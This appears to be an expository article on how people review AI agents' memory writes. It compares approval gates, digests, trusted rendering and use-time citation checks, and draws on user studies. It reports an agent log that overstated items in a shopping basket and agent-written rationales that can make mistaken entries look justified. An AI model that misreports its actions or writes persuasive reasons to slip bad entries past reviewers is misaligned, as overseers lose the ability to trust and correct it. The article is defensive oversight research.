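A reviewer who sees the proposed entry "The user has approved deployments without tests" may want to know what it is based on. An approval gate can show a reason, and memorywire has an optional field for one. But the agent that proposes the entry may also write the reason, summarise what happened and choose which passages to cite. If it has misread permission for one release as a general rule, the reason, summary and citations will probably all reflect that mistake and seem to confirm each other.

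People sometimes take an agent's word for what it has done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, believed the agent's log when it listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two. A reviewer of memory entries often has nothing similar to check the agent's account against, because developers build agents "to surface their own processing on their own terms" (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026).

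### What a reason can prove

A convincing reason is evidence for an entry only if the agent would have had more trouble writing one for a bad entry. Let $r$ mean that the reviewer sees a convincing reason, and let $h$ again be the share of entries that are harmful. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid r)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid r)} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{P(r \mid \text{harmful})}{P(r \mid \text{harmless})}$$

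As an invented example, suppose that 2% of entries are harmful, and that the agent writes a convincing reason for 95% of the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones. After reading such a reason, the reviewer should still think there is a 1.9% chance that the entry is harmful. Suppose the reviewer instead checks the original conversation, which seems to support 95% of the harmless entries but only 20% of the harmful ones. An entry that passes this check has a 0.4% chance of being harmful. Language models can write fluently in support of almost anything, so the last fraction in the equation is probably close to 1 for their reasons.

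A gate can show other kinds of support, which come from different places and miss different errors:

| Support | Who produces it | Example for the deployment entry | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The agent | "The user was happy to skip the tests on Friday" | Anything the agent misunderstood |
| Quotation | Software, which copies the user's message | "Skip the tests this once" | Other messages that change the meaning |
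| Diff | Software, which compares the proposal with the store | One entry added, none altered | Whether the new entry is true |
| Independent check | A person or program that reads the history without the rationale | "The message covers one release" | The checker's own mistakes |

An agent can misquote, so a quotation is reliable only if software copies it from the record. Even then, the agent may have chosen which message to quote, as it did in the violin example. A second copy of the same model is a weak check because it may misread the conversation in the same way.

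### Explanations and acceptance

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. An AI system suggested each answer and showed its confidence. The system was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the phrases that made a review sound positive.

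Explanations made people more likely to accept a suggestion whether or not it was correct. For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, with accuracy on the beer reviews at 88% with explanations and 89% with the confidence figure alone. The book reviews were a partial exception, because people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

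Sources seem to affect people differently from explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Each person also saw a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both:

| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
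|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Only participants who had sources agreed with correct answers more often than with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers by about 9 percentage points, which suggests that a gate shouldn't simply show all the available information. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, so showing the passage on the screen would be better than linking to it.

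Explanations also made people less curious. When a correct answer had no sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of participants who were likely to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%. A reviewer who is satisfied with the agent's reason may likewise never open the conversation it is based on.

However, a reason can also help people notice a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that showed otherwise.

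Summaries of an agent's work have a similar problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With only 12 people in each study, the size of these effects is very uncertain. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, the 36 participants were also often highly confident when they missed defects in an agent's code that caused no visible failure. Some had made only generic checks, which didn't reveal the defect.

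### When explanations helped

The clearest result in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 university students each answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was wrong on four of them. Students who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of its correct ones and found the right answer in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. For students who also saw an explanation written by a language model, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

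This conflicts with what Bansal and colleagues found for LSAT questions, and the reason isn't clear. Cohen and colleagues showed one group the expert explanations from the earlier study, and that group recovered from 36.2% of the AI's errors, somewhat more than the group that saw no explanation. But the later study's participants were students with scientific or technical backgrounds rather than online workers, and each group had only 20 people. The comparison group in the earlier study also saw the AI's confidence.

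In an experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer and then its explanation. Accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after it, while confidence rose.

Explanations may have helped with LSAT questions because each question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it. But an agent's reason for a memory entry usually refers to a conversation that isn't on the screen. If the gate also displayed the relevant passage, the reason might help the reviewer find the words that matter.

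### Deciding before reading the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer the question themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

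When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the three designs that made people stop and think, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI picked the right ingredient on the same questions 49% of the time, so even a delayed suggestion lowered accuracy a lot. The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs, so it doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

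Accuracy across all questions, including those the AI got right, was almost the same with and without these designs (57% and 56%). The extra thought probably also led people to reject some good suggestions. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that best kept them from following bad advice. This matters for a memory gate because users can often turn it off. A compulsory 30-second wait per write would also add 8.3 hours to reviewing 1,000 writes.

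In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), the people least influenced by planted misinformation tended to read the task carefully first and work more independently, without being told to. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely both to work this way and to resist misinformation.

A gate could also require the best argument against storing an entry. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a language model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

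### Eighty volunteers and 960 approvals

All these experiments involved advice about a question. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied the approval of an agent's requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of each person's requests were legitimate, and six would have broken a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows it contains the raw invoices.

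Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The simplest gave a short description of the action. Another gave its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The other two added the user's original instructions and a full record of what the agent had done. One of these listed the events chronologically, while the other linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

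| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log by time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with more information approved fewer unsafe requests but also fewer legitimate ones. A display that only made people stricter would produce that pattern too. The signal-detection model in the previous section can separate the two effects. In that model, the reviewer's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is

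$$\delta = z(c) - z(f)$$

where $c$ and $f$ are again the shares of harmful and harmless requests rejected, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. From the simplest interface to the most elaborate, $\delta$ comes to about 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. If people with the short description had merely become strict enough to catch 76% of the unsafe requests, as the group with the linked display did, the model predicts that they would have rejected about 29% of the legitimate ones. The linked-display group rejected 14%. So judgement seems to have improved, although this calculation pools different people and ignores sampling error.

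Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Whether organising the facts also helped is less certain. After adjustment, approvals of unsafe requests were an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked display than with the log (95% interval: 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher). Approvals of legitimate requests were an estimated 1.7 points lower (10.9 lower to 7.5 higher). When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

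None of the tested interfaces showed a reason written by the agent, none of the requests was a memory entry, and half of the requests were unsafe. If people behaved the same way with 1,000 memory writes of which 10 were harmful, reviewers using the linked display would catch 7 or 8 of the 10, compared with 4 or 5 for reviewers using the short description. They would also wrongly reject about 140 harmless writes instead of 82, and take 9.2 hours instead of 4.5. Because of the low-prevalence effect, real reviewers would probably reject fewer of both the harmful and the harmless writes.

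### Who should write the description

The linked display takes its facts from a program that records what the agent does and never reads the agent's own account. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) make this a general principle, which they call trusted rendering. Software that the agent can't influence builds the approval screen from the exact request that the software will carry out. The agent's explanation may appear only in a separate box labeled untrusted, and two different requests must never look the same on the screen.

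The researchers tested the principle with 15 language models as approvers. The models rejected 30% of the harmful requests when they were given only the agent's description and 98% when they were given the software's version. They rejected no harmless requests with the agent's description and 16% with the software's version. Most of those wrong rejections happened because the test used placeholder text for message contents, which the models treated as suspicious.

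No people took part, so these figures aren't estimates of human catch rates. The models made almost the same decisions whether or not the software's version included the agent's explanation. But when the researchers simulated an approver who always believes the agent, the software's version helped only after they removed the explanation. The earlier experiments suggest that some people would behave like that approver at least sometimes.

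Trusted rendering helps reviewers less with memory writes than with actions. If an agent asks to send an email, software can show who will receive it, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. For a memory write, software can show the exact text, the entries it would change and the session it came from. The reviewer then knows what the agent will store, but not whether it is true, because the text is still the agent's claim about the user. A short summary of an entry would be worse, since the reviewer would be relying on one piece of the agent's writing to approve another.

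To help reviewers check whether an entry is true, software has to find evidence without relying on the agent's account. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a program that sorts an agent's records, without using a language model, into requests, actions and responses, each linked to the original. Eight models, again used in place of human reviewers, then searched real coding sessions for decisions that the user ought to check. Seven of them did better with the sorted records than with the raw ones, but the best score was only about 0.52 out of 1.

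Such software can be wrong too. In a test with 120 violations, the program behind Hossain and colleagues' display missed seven and gave no definite result for six. They warn that a confident but false statement of the consequence could mislead reviewers, and they haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice such an error.

### One entry in three displays

Suppose that the user allowed one untested release on a Friday evening, and that the agent now proposes "The user has approved deployments without tests". A gate could present the entry in any of these ways:

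| On the screen | Reason only | Source and diff | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reason | "The user was happy to release without tests on Friday, so this will save time in future." | None | Appears after the reviewer answers the question below |
| User's message, copied by software | None | "It's only a spelling mistake. Skip the tests this once." | Same message |
| Diff, with a related entry | None | One entry added. Already stored: "Run the tests before every deployment" | Same diff |
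| What the reviewer does | Approves or rejects | Approves or rejects | Says whether the message allows one release or all releases, reads the reason, then approves or rejects |

No published experiment appears to have compared displays like these for memory entries. The prediction below is based on effects measured in studies of factual questions, logic problems, meals and agent actions.

Showing only the agent's reason would probably lead people to approve more entries, both good and bad. The agent's statement about Friday is true, which makes its conclusion easier to accept. A careful reader might still notice that one release doesn't justify a rule about all future releases.

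If reviewers saw the source quotation and the diff, more of them would probably reject this entry, because they could see that the stored instruction contradicts "this once". They might also reject some good entries whose support is elsewhere in the conversation. The quotation would help less with stale entries and technical claims.

Asking the reviewer for a judgement first would probably add little here, because the user's message is so clear. It could matter more if the user had replied "Sounds good" to a list of several plans, because the reviewer would have to decide what that reply covered before seeing the agent's interpretation. But in the experiments with people described above, the advice or request was wrong between 16% and 50% of the time, which gave participants a reason to keep thinking. If nearly every memory entry is fine, reviewers may start answering the extra question automatically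 too.

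## Is one digest better than a request for every entry?

An approval gate can send a request for each entry as the agent proposes it, or collect the proposals in a digest, a list that a person reviews in one sitting. If an agent proposes 40 entries in a day and each takes 20 seconds to read, the reading takes about 13 minutes either way. A digest saves interruptions, and some reading if several proposals repeat each other.

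If the store is small, the reviewer could also skip the individual writes and read the whole memory once a day. The table compares the three methods for 40 writes to the Hermes notes file.

| | Request for every entry | Daily digest | Daily reading of the whole store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading time | 13 minutes | 13 minutes, less any duplicates | 3 to 5 minutes |
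| Conversation behind the entry | Fresh in the user's mind | Up to a day old | Possibly months old |
| Wait before an entry can take effect | Until the user answers | Up to a day | None |
| Related entries | Only if the software finds them | Those proposed the same day | All that are still in memory |
| Easiest way to skip the reading | Click through 40 prompts | Approve the whole list | Close the file |

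### What the interruptions cost

Forty requests over eight hours come to one every 12 minutes. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, reports on a study in which a notification disrupted people's concentration for about seven seconds. At that rate, 40 requests would disrupt concentration for less than five minutes a day. But a person who stops to judge an entry also has to find their place in their work again, which probably takes longer than recovering from a notification.

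Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised field experiment with 237 people, using an app that delivered phone notifications in batches (*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*). According to their summary, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, three batches a day improved attention and left people feeling happier, more productive and less stressed.

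The evidence on email is weaker. Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger (2022), in *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, studied a Dutch financial company where management introduced batching. Employees in the batching group had fewer email interruptions than the comparison group, and less emotional exhaustion right afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the researchers call the earlier evidence mixed.

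Neither study tested whether people make better decisions about messages that arrive in batches. The results do give reason to expect that reviewers would find digests more pleasant, which may make them less likely to turn off the gate. With three digests a day, each would hold 13 or 14 of the 40 entries and take about four and a half minutes to review.

A digest saves more time if the software groups duplicates. If 8 of the 40 proposals repeat others in different words, the reviewer can skip almost three minutes of reading. A digest can also leave out proposals that the agent has since corrected. Suppose that in the morning the agent proposes recording that a server uses port 22, and in the afternoon it discovers that the server uses port 2222. With separate requests, the reviewer may approve the wrong port before the agent finds the right one.

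### Context and delay

Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) describes a digest that covers a single turn of a conversation with a coding agent rather than a whole day. Augment's agent used to store memories automatically, and users could check them only by opening the raw memory file. Now the agent drafts a memory, and the summary at the end of its turn shows a line such as "1 Pending Memory". Clicking that line opens a review screen inside the chat, where the user can approve, edit or discard each draft.

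Augment's review screen keeps most of the advantage of an immediate request. A user who typed "Skip the tests this once" a minute ago will see at once that the draft "The user has approved deployments without tests" is wrong. The user also chooses when to look, so the drafts don't interrupt anything. Augment says it designed the screen in response to complaints about low-quality memories, but gives no figures on how many users open it or what they reject.

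A digest has to include more evidence when it covers a longer interval. By five o'clock the user may remember agreeing to something on Friday but not the words "this once", so the digest would need to quote them. The agent also has to work without the entries until the user approves them. If proposals arrive evenly over eight hours and the user reviews them at the end, the average entry waits four hours.

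According to Automation Anywhere's *Agent Memory Overview*, proposed memories expire if no administrator reviews them within seven days. An administrator who reviewed them every two weeks would therefore lose about half of them.

### Entries that belong together

A daily digest shows the day's proposals side by side, but many dangerous combinations of entries form over months. Suppose the user agreed in March that corrections to the home page can go out without tests, and the agent proposes an entry in October saying that the checkout form is now on the home page. The October digest will contain only the October entry. The software has to retrieve the March entry from the memory store, and it could do that just as well for a single request.

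MemoryPlugin's *The Field Guide to AI Memory* describes a design that reviews memories already in the store instead of the day's proposed entries. A language model reads a cluster of similar memories and proposes changes, which take effect only if a person accepts them. It may propose merging two to five near-duplicates into one entry, or combining "Works at Google" with a later entry to give "worked at Google, now works at Stripe". A reviewer can judge the second kind of change only by seeing both old entries together. However, clustering groups entries on the same subject, so it can miss entries on different subjects that are dangerous in combination.

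Even when related facts are on the same screen, people may not connect them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the agent's actions in chronological order approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests in 12-step workflows, and people who saw the same facts linked approved 13. The groups were small and the overall difference was uncertain, but the result suggests that a digest should group entries by subject instead of listing them in the order the agent wrote them.

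### The end of a long list

Software developers also review changes in lists, usually with the files in alphabetical order. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change to five files, without telling them that it contained two defects. Developers found one defect equally well in the first file and the last, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of developers found that defect in the first file, about a quarter would find it in the last. Each file was at most 63 lines long, so attention can fall even within a fairly short review.

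Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for similar effects in 330,343 proposed changes from 182 open-source projects in *Does Order Matter?*. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten additional files would lower them by about 60%. The share of files later found to have a bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth.

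That rise is modest, and files with more comments were no less likely to have a later bug, so missing comments don't prove poor review. The share of files with later bugs was lowest in changes of around ten files and higher in both very small and very large ones, so the results don't favour the smallest possible batch. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. But this is a correlation, and developers may make one-file changes for different reasons than ten-file changes.

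A memory entry is far shorter than a file, so ten files doesn't translate into ten entries. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) notes that even for code, there is very little quantitative guidance on how large a change should be, although it cites research in which smaller changes received more effective reviews. An operator could still expect the fortieth entry in a digest to get less attention than the first. Putting the riskiest entries first would help if the software can identify them. Otherwise, a random order prevents the same kind of entry from always coming last.

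A digest puts 40 similar decisions into 13 minutes, and that kind of repetition leads to habituation. Separate requests may have an advantage because the reviewer does other work between them. No published study appears to have compared the two for memory entries.

### Approving the whole list

A person who clicks through 40 separate prompts without much thought still has each entry on the screen for a moment, but a button that approves everything removes that brief display. Hermes has a command that does this, `/memory approve all`, which Nous Research recommends to users whose agent has forgotten something. Hermes then shows the full text of any entries that the approved changes overwrote or removed, so a user may discover a mistake just after approving it.

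The review screen for AuditAgent, a tool that checks blockchain programs for faults, makes approval easier than rejection. According to Nethermind's *pending changes*, the screen shows each proposed memory with a rationale and, if it would replace something, a before-and-after comparison. Rejecting a proposal requires a written reason, which helps the tool make better proposals later. Accepting one requires no reason, and an "Accept All" button covers every category at once. A reviewer who slightly doubts an entry but has no time to explain why has an incentive to accept it.

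If 1 proposal in 100 is harmful, the chance that a list of 40 contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

Someone who approves a list of that size every working day without reading it would store a harmful entry on about one day in three. Rejecting the whole list would avoid this but would also discard about 40 good entries.

Bulk approval can be reasonable after someone has read the list. A reviewer who finds two bad entries among 40 should be able to reject those two and accept the other 38 with one click. The log should then record a bulk approval, because 38 individual approvals would suggest 38 separate decisions. The software could also limit bulk approval to entries the reviewer has displayed, although this doesn't prove that anyone read them.

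The troubleshooting entry for "Too many pending memories" in Odin AI's *Memory Settings* advises users to review memories on a regular schedule and reject low-confidence or irrelevant candidates. That shortens the queue, but the agent may give a high confidence score to an entry that is mistaken and harmful.

### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan resembles a digest because it describes several steps at once. People may review more carefully when they see everything together, but the difference in rejection rates doesn't establish this.

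Part of the difference could be simple arithmetic. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and the objections are independent, the chance that a plan of $n$ steps contains at least one objectionable step is

$$1 - 0.97^{n}$$

A user who rejected 3% of prompts and gave each step of a plan as much attention as each prompt would reject 39% of 16-step plans, or 13 times the rate for prompts. Real plans vary in length and objections aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't explain Anthropic's figures, but it shows why a rejection rate per bundle can't be compared with a rate per item. By the same formula, a reviewer who rejects 3% of memory entries would find something to reject in 70% of digests with 40 entries.

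Plans also differ from permission requests in content. A user may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem, takes too long or uses a library they dislike, none of which is dangerous. A permission request often concerns a routine command that follows from a plan the user has already accepted. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans or how many plans contained something harmful, so the 39% doesn't measure the catch rate. Its experiment with planted commands tested only single prompts.

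Few products ask for one decision about several actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. Most of the 15 ask about one command or call at a time. Among research designs, IsolateGPT bundles related actions into one request and ACE asks for a single decision on an abstract plan. The coding agent Devin asks twice, first about the plan and then about the finished code.

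Wang and colleagues point out that an abstract plan is easier to understand but shows less detail. They worked from papers and public documentation and ran no user studies, so their survey shows what designers have chosen, not whether those choices work. The loss of detail would be serious for memory, because a user might approve a plan to "record what we learned about releases" without knowing that one of the entries will say that tests are optional. An operator who wanted users to approve plans could follow Devin's example and have them check the exact wording afterwards.

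### Reading the whole store

The Hermes notes file is limited to 2,200 characters however much the agent writes, so a person can read all of it in three to five minutes. If the agent proposes 40 writes in a day, later proposals will have replaced most of them by evening, and the reader sees only what is left. The reader also sees all the entries together, as the agent will.

A digest that shows only the memory file's current text doesn't show what the agent has removed. If the agent deleted "Run the tests before every deployment" to make room, the user would have to notice that it was missing. Software could mark the differences if it had a copy of the previous day's file.

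A hard limit also makes the agent discard useful memories. Nous Research gives the example of adding a 250-character entry to a file that already holds 2,100 characters. The agent has to free about 150 characters, roughly the length of a short entry. Once the file is full, each addition therefore means deleting about one old entry, or cutting the details that made several of them accurate. Hermes can still search its past conversations for a lost fact, but only if it has a reason to look.

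Provenance is among the first details lost when entries are shortened. Nous Research's advice on writing entries includes an example it considers too verbose, which begins with a date and explains how the agent learned the fact. The examples it recommends omit both. Those entries hold more useful information per character, but a reviewer would want the date and the source. An operator could keep these details outside the size-limited file, where they would take up none of the agent's space.

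Larger stores take much longer to read. Claude Code loads up to 25 kilobytes of notes, about 11 times as much text as the Hermes file. If the entries are the same length, that is 90 to 170 entries, which would take half an hour to an hour to read. People are unlikely to do that often. Eleven of the 12 developers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed rarely read their agents' instruction files in full as the files grew, and couldn't confirm which rules the agent was following.

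An interface can combine the methods. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a browser-based tool that shows all the memory entries an agent has loaded, along with proposed updates that the user can review before the agent saves them. The user can then compare a new entry with all the entries currently influencing the agent, though these may be only a small part of a large store.

### Inspecting a reorganised copy

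Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a way to review a whole memory store before it takes effect. A dream is a background job in which a model reads an existing store and the records of 1 to 100 past sessions. The model then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding patterns it found across sessions. The job takes minutes to a few hours and never changes the original store. The operator can inspect the new store, then attach it to future sessions or discard it.

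Review is optional. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced dreaming as a research preview, says the feature can also update memory automatically.

An operator who finds one bad entry can edit it without discarding the whole copy, but finding it may be difficult. If the new store holds 500 entries, reading them all at 20 seconds each takes almost three hours, and a merged entry can look fine until someone compares it with the originals. Anthropic describes how to open the new store but doesn't describe a list of what changed, so an operator would want to build one. Failed and cancelled dreams also leave partial copies, which an operator shouldn't mistake for finished ones.

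Delay causes a problem here as well, because a dream starts from a clone of the store. If agents keep writing to the original while someone spends a week inspecting the new store, the new one will presumably lack that week's entries. The operator will lose them unless they add them to the new store or run another dream.

### Digests of entries already in use

A digest can list memory writes staged for approval or entries that already influence the agent, and the two lists can look almost identical. If the user never opens the digest, staged writes stay out of the agent's memory, while entries already in use remain there. For entries in use, an "Approve" button would be misleading because they are already in effect. "Keep" and "Delete" would be more accurate labels.

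Hermes gives users both kinds of list when its approval gate is off. `/journey` shows a timeline of saved entries and skills, which the user can edit or delete. `/memory pending` lists only staged changes and removals, so a user who finds it empty might wrongly conclude that the agent has learned nothing.

Dreams has a similar complication, because agents write to the original store as they work and only the reorganised copy is held for inspection. An operator who discards the copy because it contains "The user has approved deployments without tests" should check the original too, since the sentence may have come from there.

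## Should entries be checked when written, when used or in a later audit?

Memory entries can be checked at three points. A write-time check takes place before an entry becomes live. At this point, a digest of staged writes lets a person stop a bad entry before it has any effect. A use-time check takes place when an agent retrieves an entry for a task and is about to act on it. An audit examines stored entries later, either on a schedule or after something has gone wrong, and a digest of entries already in use lets a person remove bad ones.

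Suppose a user lets one release go out untested on a Friday evening, and the agent proposes the memory entry "The user has approved deployments without tests." A reviewer who checks the entry that night can compare it with a conversation the user still remembers, but can't know which releases it will affect. Three months later, an agent retrieves the entry while preparing a change to the payment page. A reviewer who checks it then knows which release it affects, but has to look up what the user said that Friday while the release waits. An auditor a month after that can see which releases went out untested and whether any failed, but by then customers may have paid the wrong amount.

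| | When written | When used | In a later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | The conversation, still fresh | The task and the current facts | What agents did with the entry |
| Number of checks | One per write | One per retrieval | One per stored entry, each audit |
| Harm that can come first | None | None, if the check finishes before the agent acts | Every use since the entry went live |
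| An entry that was true and is now outdated | Too early to notice | Noticeable | Noticeable at the next audit |

Few systems have a separate check between writing and use. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent memory, most work that addresses the problem does so by filtering entries at retrieval.

Checks at writing and at use also fix different faults. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory designs on facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When the store kept every version and searched by similarity, the top result was outdated for 53% of questions. Putting the more recent of the top two results first, a simple fix at use, raised the share of questions whose top result was correct and current from 46% to 93%. But the old version usually stayed in the list, where the model could still read it. Murshed also compared two methods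 that always returned the same top result and differed only in the rest of the list. When the models answering the questions couldn't see dates, old versions in the list lowered one model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the other's by 66.

Replacing the old version of a fact at write time keeps it out of the list, but only if the software recognises that the two sentences describe the same fact. A method that matched full names put the current fact first 97% of the time when every sentence repeated the full name. That fell to 17% when later sentences used a short form, such as a surname.

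### How Copilot Memory checks facts before use

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has built its coding assistant, Copilot, to check memory entries when it uses them. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), individual subscribers no longer have to turn the memory feature on. The feature stores each user's preferences and facts about a repository, which is a project's code and its history.

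In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub explains that its engineers considered a background service to remove duplicate and outdated entries. They thought it would be complex and expensive, and agents would still have had to resolve conflicts when they read the entries. Instead, they had the agent cite the files and line numbers that support each fact, because looking up a few lines of code is much easier than finding a useful fact about a large program.

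In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a change notices that three files give the same version number for the program's API, the interface other programs use. It stores the fact that the three must match, with a citation to each file and a reason. When another session starts, the software adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt, with an instruction to check the cited lines before applying any of them. If the code contradicts the memory or a cited location doesn't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the citations support the memory and it is useful, the agent can store it again to refresh its date.

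The check uses the current branch, the version of the code the agent is working on. This matters because Copilot can also learn facts from proposed changes that the team later abandoned. If an agent recorded a new naming rule for log files from such a proposal, the check should show that the rule never reached the code.

Copilot deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, but the timer may restart each time Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry, according to GitHub's *About GitHub Copilot Memory*. Deleting unused entries keeps the store small, so an auditor has less to read. It offers little protection against a false entry that passes Copilot's checks, because continued use can keep that entry in the store.

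In the design GitHub's engineers describe, the model is prompted to check an entry whose text is already in its context window. A model that skips the check or does it badly can still act on the entry, so GitHub's announcement goes too far in claiming that "stale or inaccurate context is never used".

### GitHub's tests

To test the citation check, GitHub put false memories into repositories. The memories contradicted the code, and their citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent locations. GitHub reports that in all test cases, agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories.

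GitHub doesn't report how many cases there were or how often agents rejected good memories. The false memories were also easy to catch. A harder test would use memories that cite real lines that seem to support a false conclusion, as the passages about the violin and the piano did in Liu and Zhao's study.

Two further experiments compared agents with and without memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on the review agent's comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. GitHub found both differences highly statistically significant, so memory with use-time checks seems to help in practice. But no group had memory without the checks, so we can't tell from these results how much the checks contributed. A merged change can also contain a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

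### Preferences and general lessons

A citation works well for a fact such as "The log files are in this folder", because the fact can be checked against the code. A preference can't be checked this way. Copilot's citations for preferences may include the user's own words, but a quotation such as "Skip the tests this once" can show only that the user once said it, not whether they would say it today. GitHub's documentation says only that Copilot uses its "best judgment" to confirm that a preference still applies.

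A model may also notice that a preference is out of date and use it anyway. *STALE* (2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in which later information implicitly conflicted with an earlier memory. Models that recognised a memory was outdated didn't always apply the update, and models often accepted questions that assumed the old information was still true. If a user asks for "the usual quick release", the request may make the deployment entry look current.

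General lessons fall somewhere between facts and preferences. In GitHub's own example, the cited lines show that three files contain the same version number today, but the rule that they *must* match is a conclusion about what would go wrong if they didn't. An agent that opens all three files could confirm the citations and still be wrong about the rule. Someone would have to change one number and see what breaks to test it, which takes much longer than reading three lines.

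### When an agent can check only some entries

Checking every entry before use may take too long, in which case the agent has to choose which entries to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave language models six one-line memories and let them open the source records behind two. One memory was about a discount that had lost the company customers, and it included a ban on using the discount again. In some versions of the scenario, a newer record had withdrawn the ban, and a model that checked the memory would see that record.

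In the main run, agents checked this memory in about 20% of episodes. When Nakayashiki removed the ban from its wording, they checked it in 67%, so a firm statement seems to have discouraged checking. Where the ban no longer applied, agents still followed it in 77% of episodes. When Nakayashiki then forced one of the two checks to be used on this memory, decisions matching the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, so the agents could use the correction well enough once they saw it.

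The forced check relied on the experimenter knowing which memory was outdated, which nobody would know in ordinary use. In a further experiment, agents checked the outdated memory in 17% of episodes when they could make two checks and 89% when they could make four. With two checks, telling agents to prefer checking memories that limit a possible action worked about as well as forcing the check. That instruction wouldn't necessarily help with the deployment entry, which grants permission instead of limiting an action. An operator would have to tell the agent to check permissions too.

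### When checking at use saves work

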